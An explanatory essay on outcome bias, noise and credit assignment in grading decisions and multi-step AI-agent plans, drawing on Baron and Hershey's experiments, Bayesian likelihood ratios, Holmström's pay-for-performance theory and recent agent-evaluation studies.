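# Outcome bias and noisy credit assignment when grading multi-step plans

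## Decisions, results and credit: the basic ideas

Outcome bias is the habit of rating a decision by its result, even when the result adds nothing to what the rater already knew about the decision. Credit assignment, a related problem from computer science, is the problem of working out which steps in a multi-step plan were responsible for its overall success or failure. Anyone who grades plans by their results faces both problems, because a result depends partly on the decision and partly on luck.

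*Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) describes an experiment on how people judge decisions, which included two medical cases that differ only in their outcome. In the first, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition has had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of the people who have this operation die from it. His physician decides to go ahead, and the operation succeeds. In the second case, the operation fails and the man dies. A reviewer should judge the physician's decision the same way in both cases, because the physician made the same choice with the same information, before the outcome was known.

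### A decision is a bet

*Decision quality* is how good a choice was, given what the decision maker could have known at the time. The standard is what they could have known rather than what they did know, so a physician who never looked up the death rate decided badly, even if surgery was the right call. The *outcome*, or result, is what happened after the choice. *Luck* is the part of the outcome that the decision did not determine, which here is whether the patient fell among the 8%. The two physicians made equally good decisions but had different luck, and a reviewer who reads only the last line of each file can't tell.

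Decision analysts, who study choices under uncertainty, regard this as elementary. Baron and Hershey quote Ward Edwards, a founder of the psychology of decision making, who wrote in 1984 that "A decision is therefore a bet" and that its evaluation must depend on "the stakes and the odds, not on the outcome". Without bypass surgery, the man can expect about 10 more years, in pain. If the figure of 70 applies to patients who survive the operation, surgery offers a 92% chance of about 15 years, or 13.8 years on average, mostly free of pain. A patient who cares above all about the next few months might reasonably refuse, but whether the man lived does not affect the case for or against surgery.

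Poker players use "resulting" as a pejorative for judging a play by whether it won the hand. The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026) explains that the right play may have only a 51% chance of winning, so it will often lose, but a player who sticks to it still comes out ahead over many hands. That explanation covers only the odds, and Edwards's point also depends on the stakes. For example, paying $10 for a 30% chance at a $50 pot is a good bet because it earns $8 on average (0.3 × $50 − 0.7 × $10), even though it loses seven times in ten.

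The complaint about resulting is much older than poker. Baron and Hershey also quote Antoine Arnauld, who wrote in 1662 that people "fail to discriminate between fortune and wisdom". Their own argument against it is the practical one that advice has to rely on what a person can know in advance, so the outcome by itself cannot improve a decision unless the decision maker is clairvoyant.

Results can still be useful to a grader. Baron and Hershey distinguish between facts known only to the decision maker, facts known only to the judge, and facts known to both. When the decision maker knew things that the judge does not, a bad result is a fair clue that the decision was bad. Someone who knows only that a space shuttle crashed can reasonably suspect that bad decisions led to the crash. People can also learn from results about the odds in similar future cases. For example, someone who draws cards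 from an unfamiliar deck learns something about how many of them are red, but she learns nothing if she already knows that the deck is an ordinary one and puts each card back.

*Outcome bias* means rating a decision by its outcome when none of these reasons applies and the outcome adds no information about the decision's quality. In the bypass cases, the reviewer has all the information the physician had, including the 8% figure, so any difference between the two ratings is an error.

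*Hindsight bias* is believing, once the outcome is known, that it was more predictable than it was. It differs from outcome bias, though people often make both mistakes at once. After the death, a reviewer with hindsight bias concludes that the risk must have looked more like 20%. A reviewer with outcome bias can agree that the risk was 8% and that the physician knew this, and still mark the physician down because the man died.

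### Noise and bias

Whether a grader's errors matter in the long run depends on whether they cancel. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman (2021), in *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is ‘Noise.’*, an essay with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, explains the difference with a bathroom scale. A scale that reads too high on average has a *bias*. A scale that shows a different number each time someone steps on it suffers from *noise*. (Cheap scales probably have both.)

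The JCGM, the international committee that keeps the official vocabulary of measurement, calls bias "systematic error" and noise "random error". Systematic error stays constant or varies predictably when someone repeats the measurement, while random error varies unpredictably. Under the JCGM definition, the average of random error over endless repeats is generally taken to be zero, which is why averaging repeated measurements reduces noise.

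Suppose a piece of work deserves 70 points out of 100. A noisy grader misses by 20 points every time, too high or too low with equal chance. A biased grader gives it 75 every time. Now average their scores over more and more gradings:

| Scores averaged | Noisy grader's typical error | Biased grader's error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 5 |
| 16 | 5 | 5 |
| 100 | 2 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 5 |

After one score, the biased grader is much more accurate. The two are equally accurate at 16 scores, and beyond that the noisy grader's average is more accurate. The noise in the average falls with the square root of the number of scores (20/√*n*), so cutting it tenfold takes a hundred times as many scores. A grader with both faults has a typical error of √(5² + 20²/*n*), which approaches 5 but never falls below it. All this assumes that the noisy grader's errors are independent of one another. If a bad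 mood lowered a whole week's scores, averaging that week would help very little.

Whether errors cancel also depends on what is being averaged. Suppose a hospital asks a hundred reviewers to rate the physician whose patient died. Their individual quirks will mostly cancel, but they all know about the death. If that knowledge makes each of them a little harsher, the average rating will be harsher too. For this panel, the bad luck of one operation acts as a bias, and adding more reviewers would not remove it.

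Suppose the hospital instead looks at a hundred such operations by the same physician. At a risk of 8%, it should expect about eight deaths, give or take three. Luck adds noise to that total, but no single patient's luck changes it much.

Some biases remain even with a long record of results. A poker coach who counts hands won and ignores the money will mark down the $10 bet whether the record covers one hand or a million.

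### A plan with 20 steps

The physician made one decision, but most plans involve a series of decisions. The terms for grading such a series come mainly from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science in which a program learns by trying actions and receiving rewards.

Suppose a company assigns a software agent (a program that chooses and carries out its own actions) to move its customer database from an old server to a new one. The move takes 20 steps. In steps 1 to 3, the agent lists the tables and the programs that rely on them. At step 4, it makes a backup, which it may or may not test. In steps 5 to 15, it copies the tables in batches, and in steps 16 to 18, it compares the copies with the originals. At step 19, it switches the company's programs to the new server, and at step 20, it shuts down the old one. A grader then learns only whether the move succeeded, and awards 1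 point for success and 0 for failure.

*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) formally defines the following standard terms. The *agent* is whoever carries out the plan, in this case the program. The *state* is the situation at a given moment, including which tables have moved, how much disk space remains and whether the backup works. The agent may see only part of the state. For example, it doesn't know whether an untested backup works. An *action* is what the agent does at a step. A *run* is one complete attempt, from the first step to the result. Researchers also call it an episode or a trajectory.

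The *return* from a step is the total reward the agent collects from that step to the end of the run. In many problems, rewards arrive along the way, and researchers often discount later rewards so that they count for less. In the database move, the only reward comes at the end. Without a discount, the return from step 2 equals the return from step 19, so returns don't distinguish between the two steps.

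*Value* is the return that the agent can expect on average from a given state if it carries on in its usual way. *Advantage* is how much better an action is, on average, than the agent's usual behaviour in the same state. In symbols,

*A*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*),

where *V*(*s*) is the value of state *s*, and *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the average return when the agent takes action *a* in that state and then continues as usual. Suppose the agent tests its backup in half of its runs, at random, and that 84% of the runs with a test succeed against 76% of the runs without one. Just before the choice, the value is 0.80. Testing has an advantage of +0.04 and skipping the test has an advantage of −0.04.

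Nobody can observe those numbers in a single run, which ends in a 1 or a 0, and a careless run can score higher than a careful one. In one run the agent skips the test, but the copying happens to go smoothly and the grader awards 1. In another the agent tests the backup and works carefully throughout, but a power cut hits the data centre at step 17, the move fails, and the grader awards 0.

*Credit assignment* means working out how much each step contributed to the result. Pignatelli and colleagues trace the problem to the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, who in 1961 described the difficulty of dividing the credit for a success among the many decisions behind it. A step can be correct without deserving credit. In an example from their survey, the first move alone determines the outcome, so every later move is as good as any other and none of them contributes to the result.

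*Outcome grading* means scoring a plan only by its final result. *Process grading* means scoring the plan or its steps on their merits, whatever the final result. At step 4, a process grader asks whether testing the backup made sense given what the agent knew then, and ignores the power cut at step 17. But a process grader must know what a good step looks like, and may be wrong about it in the same direction every time.

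Outcome grading also depends on the grader's check measuring the right thing. Over enough runs, the luck in the database move averages out and the gap between 84% and 76% eventually shows, but more runs can't correct a bad check. Suppose the check tests whether the new database starts up but not whether records are missing. A run that loses a tenth of the customer records then scores 1 every time, and ten thousand more runs would only reinforce whatever habit loses them.

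Long plans make the problem worse because more steps share one score and more chance events fall between a given step and the result. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on AI agents that carry out long tasks, found that a single reward or pass/fail check becomes less informative as the number of steps grows. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) puts the runs of current language-model agents at 10 to more than 100 turns, and notes that dozens of correct actions can receive the same penalty as a wrong action that came before them at turn 3.

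## How much a result reveals about the decision behind it

A grader who knows only how a plan ended has some evidence about whether the plan was good. This evidence is usually weak, and the grader can calculate how weak. Whether the outcome should count at all depends on what the grader already knows about the decision.

### When a result is fair evidence

Baron and Hershey distinguish *actor information*, which only the decision maker has, *judge information*, which only the person evaluating the decision has, and *joint information*, which both have. An outcome is judge information, so it can bear on the quality of a decision only as a clue to actor information. For example, if the patient died, a reviewer who has never seen the 8% death rate can reasonably suspect a higher risk than if the patient had lived. The death is no clue to how much the patient minded his chest pain, because outcomes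 carry no information about what a decision maker valued.

Results are most useful to a judge when the decision maker knew much more than she does, especially if he has a motive to mislead her. A builder can claim that he checked the foundations, and if the judge can't inspect them, a collapsed wall may be her best evidence.

Baron and Hershey also separate the quality of a decision from responsibility for its effects. In a 1966 experiment by the psychologist Elaine Walster, people held a driver more responsible for an accident when the damage was worse. Punishing people more for worse harm can make sense as a general rule, because it is usually hard to find out what someone knew, and the severity of the harm is a clue to how negligent they were. Baron and Hershey suspect that outcome bias comes from applying this rule even when the judge already has all the facts, and experiments show that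 people do apply it in such cases.

In 1992 the same two psychologists criticised other research on judgement by outcomes for failing to show that such judgement is a bias. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied that their criticism relied on a probabilistic version of "affirming the consequent". The ordinary version is the fallacy of reasoning that because good decisions lead to good results, a good result must have come from a good decision. The probabilistic version holds only that a good result makes a good decision more likely. That inference is sound whenever good decisions succeed more often than poor ones, but this condition alone doesn't settle how much more likely.

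### What one result is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, is simplest in terms of odds:

P(good | result) / P(poor | result) = [P(good) / P(poor)] × [P(result | good) / P(result | poor)]

The left side is the odds that the decision was good, given the result. The first bracket on the right is the odds before the grader knew the result. The second is the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the result under a good decision divided by its probability under a poor one.

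Suppose that good decisions succeed 70% of the time and poor ones 60%, and that the grader starts at even odds that the decision was good. After a success, the likelihood ratio is 0.70/0.60 = 1.17, so the probability that the decision was good rises to 1.17/2.17, or about 54%. After a failure, the ratio is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75, and the probability falls to 0.75/1.75, or about 43%. A grader who gives full marks for the success and none for the failure is treating weak evidence as conclusive.

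Each further independent result multiplies the odds again. A good decision maker should expect seven successes and three failures in ten attempts, but that record raises an even prior only to 55% (1.17⁷ × 0.75³ ≈ 1.24). Reaching 95% would take about 136 results in the same proportion.

A single result can be much stronger evidence when one kind of decision almost never produces it. Suppose careless preparation destroys one rocket in 10 and careful preparation one in 1,000. If the two were equally likely beforehand, a crash multiplies the odds of carelessness by 100, raising its probability from 50% to 99%. A safe launch raises the probability of careful preparation only from 50% to 53%, because careless teams also launch nine out of ten rockets safely.

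If the grader knows both the choice and its odds, the likelihood ratio is 1. In the bypass case, the patient had an 8% chance of dying whether choosing surgery was wise or foolish, so the ratio after a death is 0.08/0.08, and the death should not change the rating.

Tomasik (2013), in *Should We Base Moral Judgments on Intentions or Outcomes?*, gives a purer example. Someone can choose to toss a fair coin. On heads, one more chicken endures life on a factory farm, and on tails, two chickens escape that life. Tossing is right because the average outcome is good, and getting heads once is no reason to stop. A long run of heads would be a reason, because it would cast doubt on whether the coin is fair, which means the tosser did not fully know the odds.

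Tomasik concludes that people should judge by actual results when attempts are frequent and failures do little harm, and by expected value when they know the odds well or can try only once or twice. His example of when to judge by expected value is the Cuban Missile Crisis. The fact that no nuclear war followed does little to justify the leaders' decision to risk one.

### Paying by results when effort is hidden

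An employer may have good reason to pay by results even when she has nothing to learn from them. In *Moral hazard and observability*, Holmström (1979) analysed a *principal*, such as an employer, who hires an agent but cannot see how hard the agent works. The agent dislikes effort, and the payoff depends partly on effort and partly on luck. If the principal could see the effort, she could penalise the wrong level and otherwise ignore the agent's luck. Because she can't, some of the pay has to depend on the payoff, so the agent, who dislikes risk, has to bear some of it.

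Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), works out how much in a simple case where effort is either high (H) or low (L). If the principal wants high effort and is indifferent to risk herself, the best pay *s*(*x*) for a payoff *x* satisfies

1/*u*′(*s*(*x*)) = λ + μ[1 − *f*_L(*x*)/*f*_H(*x*)].

Here *u*′ is how much the agent values one more dollar, *f*_H(*x*) and *f*_L(*x*) are the probability densities of the payoff under high and low effort, and λ and μ are positive constants, set so that the agent is just willing to accept the job and just prefers to work hard. An extra dollar matters less to someone who already has more, so the left side grows with pay. Pay therefore rises with *f*_H/*f*_L, a likelihood ratio like the one in Bayes' rule. The agent gets a bonus for payoffs that are more likely under high effort and a penalty for those that are more likely under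 low effort.

Holmström points out that it is surprising that pay follows the evidence, because in the model the principal already knows the agent will work hard. The contract makes hard work the agent's best choice, so the principal has nothing left to infer from the payoff. Pay still follows the evidence because that prospect makes hard work worthwhile for the agent. A principal can therefore cut an agent's pay after bad luck, as the contract requires, and consistently believe that the agent did nothing wrong.

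The *informativeness principle* settles which other facts belong in the contract. Suppose the principal can also observe a signal *y*, such as a supervisor's report, and let *f*(*x*, *y*; *a*) be the joint density of payoff and signal when the agent takes action *a*. Holmström calls the signal non-informative if, for every action and almost every *x* and *y*,

*f*(*x*, *y*; *a*) = *g*(*x*, *y*) · *h*(*x*, *a*),

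so that the factor containing *y* does not depend on the action. Now take the best contract that uses the payoff alone, and assume that under it the agent has a single best action that is not at the edge of the possible range. The principle states that some contract using both *x* and *y* makes both parties strictly better off if and only if *y* is informative, that is, if and only if the equation above fails. In words, an extra signal is worth using exactly when it adds something about what the agent did that the payoff did not already show.

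Insurance deductibles are an example. If good locks make a burglary less likely but do not affect how much a burglar takes, the burglary is evidence about the locks but the size of the loss is not. The best policy then charges a fixed deductible for any burglary and covers the rest, however large. Information about luck can also be useful. In Holmström's example, a repairman whose machine breaks down should be paid more if the fault was in a component outside his control, because knowing this changes what the breakdown implies about his work. Employers don't always follow the principle. Gauriot and Page (2018), in *Fooled by randomness*, found that footballers got more credit for shots off the goalpost that happened to go in.

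*The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* notes the principle's reputation as the most robust result in its field. However, the principle's original proof assumes a single best action, which Holmström admitted is very difficult to check outside specific problems. An informative signal may also fail to help if the contract has to take a simple form, such as a fixed percentage. Within those limits, any informative signal that costs nothing to collect has some value, however noisy it is. The principle does not give the size of that value, which may be tiny.

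### How many results a grader needs

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether one team makes better decisions than another, and that the true success rates are 70% and 60%. A conventional test accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists, in either direction, and an 80% chance of finding the difference if it is real (its *power*). The number of cases needed from each team is

*n* = [1.960 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.842 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

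where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates and *p̄* is their average. The constants 1.960 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With *p̄* = 0.65, the first term in the large bracket is 1.960 × √0.455 = 1.322 and the second is 0.842 × √0.45 = 0.565. Their sum, squared, is 3.56, and dividing by 0.10² gives 356 cases per team. A team that handles 50 such cases a year would need seven years.

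Halving the gap between the two rates roughly quadruples the number of cases needed, because the formula squares the gap. The same arithmetic applies to comparisons of AI agents, although each run there covers many test tasks. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calculates that detecting a two-point improvement takes about 9 runs per agent, while a one-point improvement takes 36. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) examined the margins that nine papers reported for methods of automatically improving agents. The median margin was 3.4 points, which takes between 5 and 23 independent runs per method to confirm, depending on the benchmark. A quarter of the margins were 1.2 points or less, and confirming a 1.2-point margin takes between 33 and 181 runs per method.

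### One weak step among twenty

A plan as long as the database move requires many more results. Suppose each of the 20 steps succeeds 97% of the time, independently of the others, and any failure ruins the move. The chance of success is 0.97²⁰ = 0.544. If the agent becomes careless at step 4, the backup, and the failure rate there rises from 3% to 10%, the chance of success becomes 0.97¹⁹ × 0.90 = 0.505. The step fails more than three times as often, but the success rate of the whole move drops by only 3.9 percentage points.

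In the formula, *p̄* is now 0.524. The terms in the bracket are 1.960 × √0.4988 = 1.384 and 0.842 × √0.4981 = 0.594, and the square of their sum is 3.91. Dividing by 0.0392² gives about 2,540 runs each with the careful agent and the careless one. A grader who could see whether the backup had worked would need about 190 runs with each.

| Steps in the plan | Success if all steps are sound | Success with one weak step | Runs needed per group |
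|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 90% | 190 |
| 5 | 86% | 80% | 580 |
| 20 | 54% | 50% | 2,540 |
| 50 | 22% | 20% | 10,500 |

The weak step removes about 7% of the successes (1 − 0.90/0.97), regardless of the plan's length. Longer plans succeed less often, so the gap in success rates narrows, while luck at the other steps still adds noise.

A single failed run is very weak evidence against step 4, raising the probability that the step is weak only from 50% to 52%. Even if the step is weak, it goes right in about 80% of failed runs, which fail for other reasons. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) notes that a pass/fail result carries at most one bit of information, and carries that much only when success and failure are equally likely. The result of the 20-step move carries close to one bit, but almost all of that information concerns the other 19 steps and ordinary luck. For a grader who starts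 at 50%, only about a thousandth of a bit concerns whether step 4 is weak.

The figure of 2,540 runs also depends on the grader already suspecting step 4. An equal weakening in any other step would produce the same 3.9-point drop, so final results alone could not show which step to fix. The same noise affects the training updates of an agent that learns from its final scores.

### When steps depend on one another

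To multiply the steps' success rates together, we have to assume that each step succeeds with the same probability whatever happened before it, and that the agent never corrects a mistake. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) states these assumptions explicitly, but real agents violate both.

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,518 runs by AI agents in software engineering, computer use and science. After a wrong step, the next step was roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong. Part of this increase probably comes from hard tasks, where every step is risky. But Sinha and colleagues showed that errors can also cause further errors. They gave language models a long series of simple additions and planted mistakes in the record of earlier answers. The more mistakes they planted,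 the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Models that reason at length before answering were largely unaffected.

When failures cluster in this way, the same average failure rate per step causes fewer runs to fail. In the extreme case, where all 20 steps succeed or fail together, a 3% failure rate leaves 97% of runs successful instead of 54%. Final results then make it easier to detect a problem, but not to find its source, because every step in a failed run looks equally bad.

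A step's reliability can also depend on the length of the plan around it. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave a small language model 100 chains of arithmetic, each in a 24-step and a 48-step version, and ran every version eight times. The first 24 steps were the same in both versions. The model got all 24 right in 697 of 800 short runs, but in only 573 of 800 long ones. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt seem to account for most of the difference. A grader who measures a step's failure rate in short tasks therefore can't assume it will be the same in long ones.

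Final results alone also cannot show how the risk of failure changes during a task. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) found that results on 170 tasks from the evaluation group METR fitted reasonably well with a constant failure rate for each minute a human would need to do the task. Under that model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Ord changed his mind in a February 2026 post, *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after a new analysis by Gus Hamilton suggested that the failure rate falls as a task proceeds.

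Zhao proved that the data cannot support the newer conclusion either. If some tasks are riskier per minute than others, averaging them produces a curve that flattens with length, just as if the risk fell within each task. The curve could look the same even if the risk within each task rose. Because this is a problem of bias rather than noise, adding more tasks, each run once and scored at the end, would not solve it. Running the same task repeatedly helps if the grader makes further assumptions, and the grader can test the most important one by recording whether each run is still correct at a fixed checkpoint.

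Repeating runs has its own drawback, because the results tend to agree. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Suppose a grader collects eight runs per task, and runs of the same task have a correlation of 0.5. If the two groups attempt different tasks, the number of runs needed grows by a factor of 1 + 7 × 0.5 = 4.5, from 2,540 to about 11,400. Giving both groups the same tasks avoids much of this increase, because each task's difficulty then cancels out of the comparison.

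### When the agent repairs its mistakes, or notices them late

Weak steps are harder to detect from outcomes when an agent can recover from its mistakes. The agents that Rahman and colleagues studied still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake. Suppose the database agent repairs 30% of its failures, whichever step they occur at. A step with a 3% failure rate then leaves an unrepaired failure only 2.1% of the time, and the success rate of the whole move rises from 54% to 65%. With the weak backup step, the success rate is 62%. The gap shrinks to 3.3 points, so detecting it takes about 3,400 runs per group instead of 2,540.

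Because agents can repair their errors, a success doesn't show that every step was correct. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) manually analyzed successful runs on 36 tasks and found that the agent had made and then repaired an error in 39% to 44% of them, depending on the training setup. Repairing only some errors may help little. Among 727 runs with errors in *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents completed the task 60.0% of the time when they recovered from every error, 18.0% when they recovered from only some, and 20.6% when they recovered from none. Easier tasks may make both recovery and success more likely, so these figures don't show how much the repairs helped.

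Many mistakes go unrepaired because nothing looks wrong at the time. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used the language model Claude to trace the original fault in 95 failed runs. The median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between fault and visible symptom was 67% of the run's length. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) found a similar delay in agents that operate ordinary computer programs. The agents' high-level mistakes spread unnoticed for a median of 17 steps, and 60% surfaced only at the final step. A grader who blames the step just before the failure will usually blame the wrong one.

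Slow feedback also limits how many results a grader can collect. A company that moves one database a week would need 49 years for 2,540 runs. It could run simulated moves in parallel, but these would help only if they failed in the same ways as real ones. Over a long wait, the agent, the software and the databases will all change, so early and late results will no longer measure the same thing. Holmström concludes that pay should depend on information that arrives late, if that information is valuable. He suggests that executives may still be able to cash in their shares and options too soon.

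## How people rate a decision once they know the result

A grader who already knows a choice and its odds should give the result no weight, because that result is then equally likely whether the decision was good or bad. In five experiments, Baron and Hershey gave participants all the relevant information the decision maker had, and also told them the result. In all five, participants rated decisions more highly when they turned out well.

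### One operation, two endings

In the first experiment, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). A rating of 0 meant that the decision and its opposite were equally good. The instructions reminded the students to rate "the quality of thinking that went into it". Fourteen of the cases formed seven pairs, and the two cases in each pair differed only in the result. Each student rated both cases, which appeared some distance apart in the list.

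Students gave the physician's decision in the bypass case an average rating of 0.85 (mildly correct) when the patient lived and −0.05 (a toss-up) when he died. The gap was smaller when the patient himself had chosen surgery (1.00 against 0.75). It was larger when a physician had picked one of two diagnostic tests that were equally good overall, with students rating the choice more than a point lower if the operation that followed failed. Only one of the seven pairs of cases, about a physician who ordered a worthless test, showed no effect. The average gap across all seven was 0.70.

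Students rated the successful case higher in 44% of the comparisons, the failed case higher in 9%, and the two equally in 46%. Many said they remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, so this design probably understates the bias.

Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether results should count. Seven said no and one was unsure, but the seven had still rated successes significantly higher. Four of the eight said that results had not influenced them, but they had rated successes higher by 0.29, 0.43, 0.71 and 1.43 points.

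The fourth experiment asked all 33 participants whether the result should count when rating a decision, and 29 said it should not. The two psychologists analysed only the answers of those 29, who still rated decisions 2.90 points higher after good results, on a scale from −30 to 30. Many admitted afterwards that the results had swayed them, and most of these said they had not thought much about the issue until the closing questions.

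People also misjudge decisions for reasons unrelated to the result. In one case from the second experiment, a woman has a 5% chance of a cancer that she and her physician will treat immediately only if the probability reaches 20%. An X-ray detects 80% of such cancers but also gives a false alarm in 20% of healthy patients. A positive X-ray would raise her probability to only 17% (0.04/0.23), so the X-ray can't change what they do, and it has its own costs and risks. Participants still rated the physician who ordered it far above the one who did not. They also marked both physicians down if the woman turned out to have cancer, by 5.6 points for the one who ordered the X-ray and 8.3 points for the one who did not.

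### Gambles on a fair wheel

People rating a medical story can always suspect that the physician knew something more. The third experiment ruled this out by having forty people rate choices between simple gambles decided by a fair roulette wheel. In one choice, a man can take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300, which is worth $240 on average. His decision to gamble got an average rating of 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost, on the scale from −30 to 30. Over four such pairs of wins and losses, the average gap was 9.91 points.

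Participants' ratings also depended on how the option a person turned down would have turned out. When the man took the safe $200, his decision was rated 9.3 if he then learned that the gamble would have paid $300, and 15.1 if he learned that it would have paid nothing. The average gap for options not taken was 5.03 points, about half the gap for gambles that people took. Hiding a decision maker's own result from a grader therefore doesn't prevent outcome bias if the grader can still see how the alternative would have turned out.

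### From the decision to the person

A bad result can also damage the reputation of the person who made the decision. In the fourth experiment, participants predicted each physician's future competence on a scale from 0 (the least competent physician in the United States) to 100 (the most competent), as if to help prospective patients choose a physician. The instructions explained that the physician never operates and has no say in who does, because participants might otherwise have blamed a death on clumsy surgery.

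The 25 people who said that results should not affect predictions about physicians still gave physicians 3.41 points more after a good result. The gap was small, and 62% of the paired predictions were equal. But the participants who were most biased about the decision were usually also the most biased about the physician (the two gaps correlated at 0.85).

In the fifth experiment, each participant saw only one result, and the better decision maker was the one who lost. The participants were 111 students in Baron's own class on thinking and decision making. Each imagined that another student would choose one of two decks and draw a card, and that a red card would win $20 for the participant and $20 for the other student. One was an ordinary deck of 26 red and 26 black cards, and the other was a "mystery deck" with an unknown mix. In two of the four conditions, the other student drew first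 from the mystery deck, put the card back, and then switched to the ordinary deck. Some participants read that both draws won, and others read that both lost.

The student who lost was right to switch, because a black card suggests that the mystery deck has few red ones. The student who won should have stayed. If every possible mix was equally likely at the start, drawing one red card raises the chance that the next is red to about 67%, and drawing one black card lowers it to about 33%. Switching to a 50% chance therefore improved the loser's odds and worsened the winner's.

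Before and after reading about these draws, participants stated how much they would pay, or would need to be paid, to let the other student make two more choices for both of them. After two wins, 13 participants became more willing to hand over the choice and 1 became less willing. After two losses, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing. About half of each group did not change. The pattern was similar when the student drew first from the ordinary deck, where the first card carries no information. Only one participant whose willingness had followed the result gave the result as a reason.

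### Larger and more recent samples

Twenty students are too few to measure the size of an effect precisely. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people online, after registering their hypotheses and analysis plan. Each participant read only one version. Before rating the decision, they had to correctly answer questions about the story, including what the death rate was and whether the operation had succeeded.

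Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death, a gap of 1.36 points, compared with 0.90 in 1988. When the patient made the decision, the ratings were 1.76 and 0.90, a gap of 0.86, compared with 0.25 in 1988. In standard deviations of the ratings (*d*), the gaps were 1.10 for the physician and 0.77 for the patient; by convention, 0.8 counts as large. The gaps are probably larger than in 1988 because each participant saw only one ending, so nobody could remember and repeat a rating of the same decision with the other ending. Most real reviewers also see only one ending.

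Each average comes from more than 170 people, so individual differences largely cancel out and the gap between the averages reflects bias. Ratings of the physician's decision also varied more after a death (standard deviation 1.55) than after a success (0.84). A hospital that asked a single reviewer about a death would therefore get a noisier rating, as well as a lower one on average. The experiment had no group that rated the decision without knowing the result, so it can't show how much of the gap comes from praise for success and how much from blame for failure.

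Unlike in the 1988 experiments, most participants in the study by Aiyer and colleagues thought that results *should* count, with average answers between 4.1 and 4.5 on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes). Only 44 of 705 people said that results should not count. Much of the difference may be because the 1988 students saw both endings of the same case, which made it obvious that the decision was the same. The two groups also came from different populations. In both studies, however, people who said that results should not count still rated the decision higher after a good result. The 44 rated it 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a death (*d* = 0.64), although so small a group gives only a rough estimate.

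The largest sample is from *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 2,058 people in the United States and included the physician's version of the bypass case. On average, people rated the decision 1.66 after a success and 0.88 after a death. About four weeks later, the same people rated the same version again, and the averages were 1.64 and 1.04. If the two groups were about equal in size, the published test statistics imply a *d* of about 0.60 the first time and 0.49 the second.

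The two versions in this survey differed in more than the ending. People who read that the operation succeeded also read that 8% of patients die from it, while people who read that the patient died saw a figure of 2%. The decision that ended in death was therefore the better bet. Anyone who judged by the odds would have rated it higher, but participants rated it lower. The gap of 0.78 points probably understates the outcome bias for this reason, though nobody can tell by how much, because the survey never varied the risk and the result separately. (A language model that imitated the same participants showed no significant gap.)

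These studies used different scales, so the last column of the table gives each gap as a share of the whole scale.

| Study | What people rated | People | Gap | Share of scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baron and Hershey, experiment 1 | Medical decisions | 20 | 0.70 | 12% |
| Experiment 2 | Physicians' decisions to operate | 41 | 4.97 | 8% |
| Experiment 2 | Patients' decisions to have surgery | 41 | 4.15 | 7% |
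| Experiment 3 | Gambles taken | 40 | 9.91 | 17% |
| Experiment 3 | Gambles declined | 40 | 5.03 | 8% |
| Experiment 4 | Medical decisions | 29 | 2.90 | 5% |
| Experiment 4 | Physicians' future competence | 25 | 3.41 | 3% |
| Aiyer and colleagues | Physician's decision | 345 | 1.36 | 23% |
| Aiyer and colleagues | Patient's decision | 347 | 0.86 | 14% |
| Toubia and colleagues, first wave | Physician's decision | 2,058 | 0.78 | 13% |

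Intelligence seems to offer little protection against outcome bias. In seven studies reported in *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability*, Stanovich and West (2008) found that many thinking biases are uncorrelated with cognitive ability. The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* lists outcome bias as one of these biases when each person sees only one version of a case. This evidence comes from university students, whose abilities vary less than those of the general population.

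### Hindsight bias adds a second error

All these experiments stated the odds, or at least limited what anyone could know about them. In most real reviews, nobody wrote the odds down, so the reviewer has to estimate how risky the decision looked beforehand, and hindsight bias distorts that estimate.

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the classic experiments. Students in Israel read short accounts of historical events and clinical cases, each with four possible outcomes. One account concerned a war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some students estimated the probability of each outcome without knowing what had happened. Others made the same estimates after reading an extra sentence that presented one outcome as fact, whether or not it was true. In one group of students, the average estimate for a British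 victory was 34% among those not told an outcome and 57% among those told the British had won. Students gave the reported outcome a higher probability in all 24 such comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

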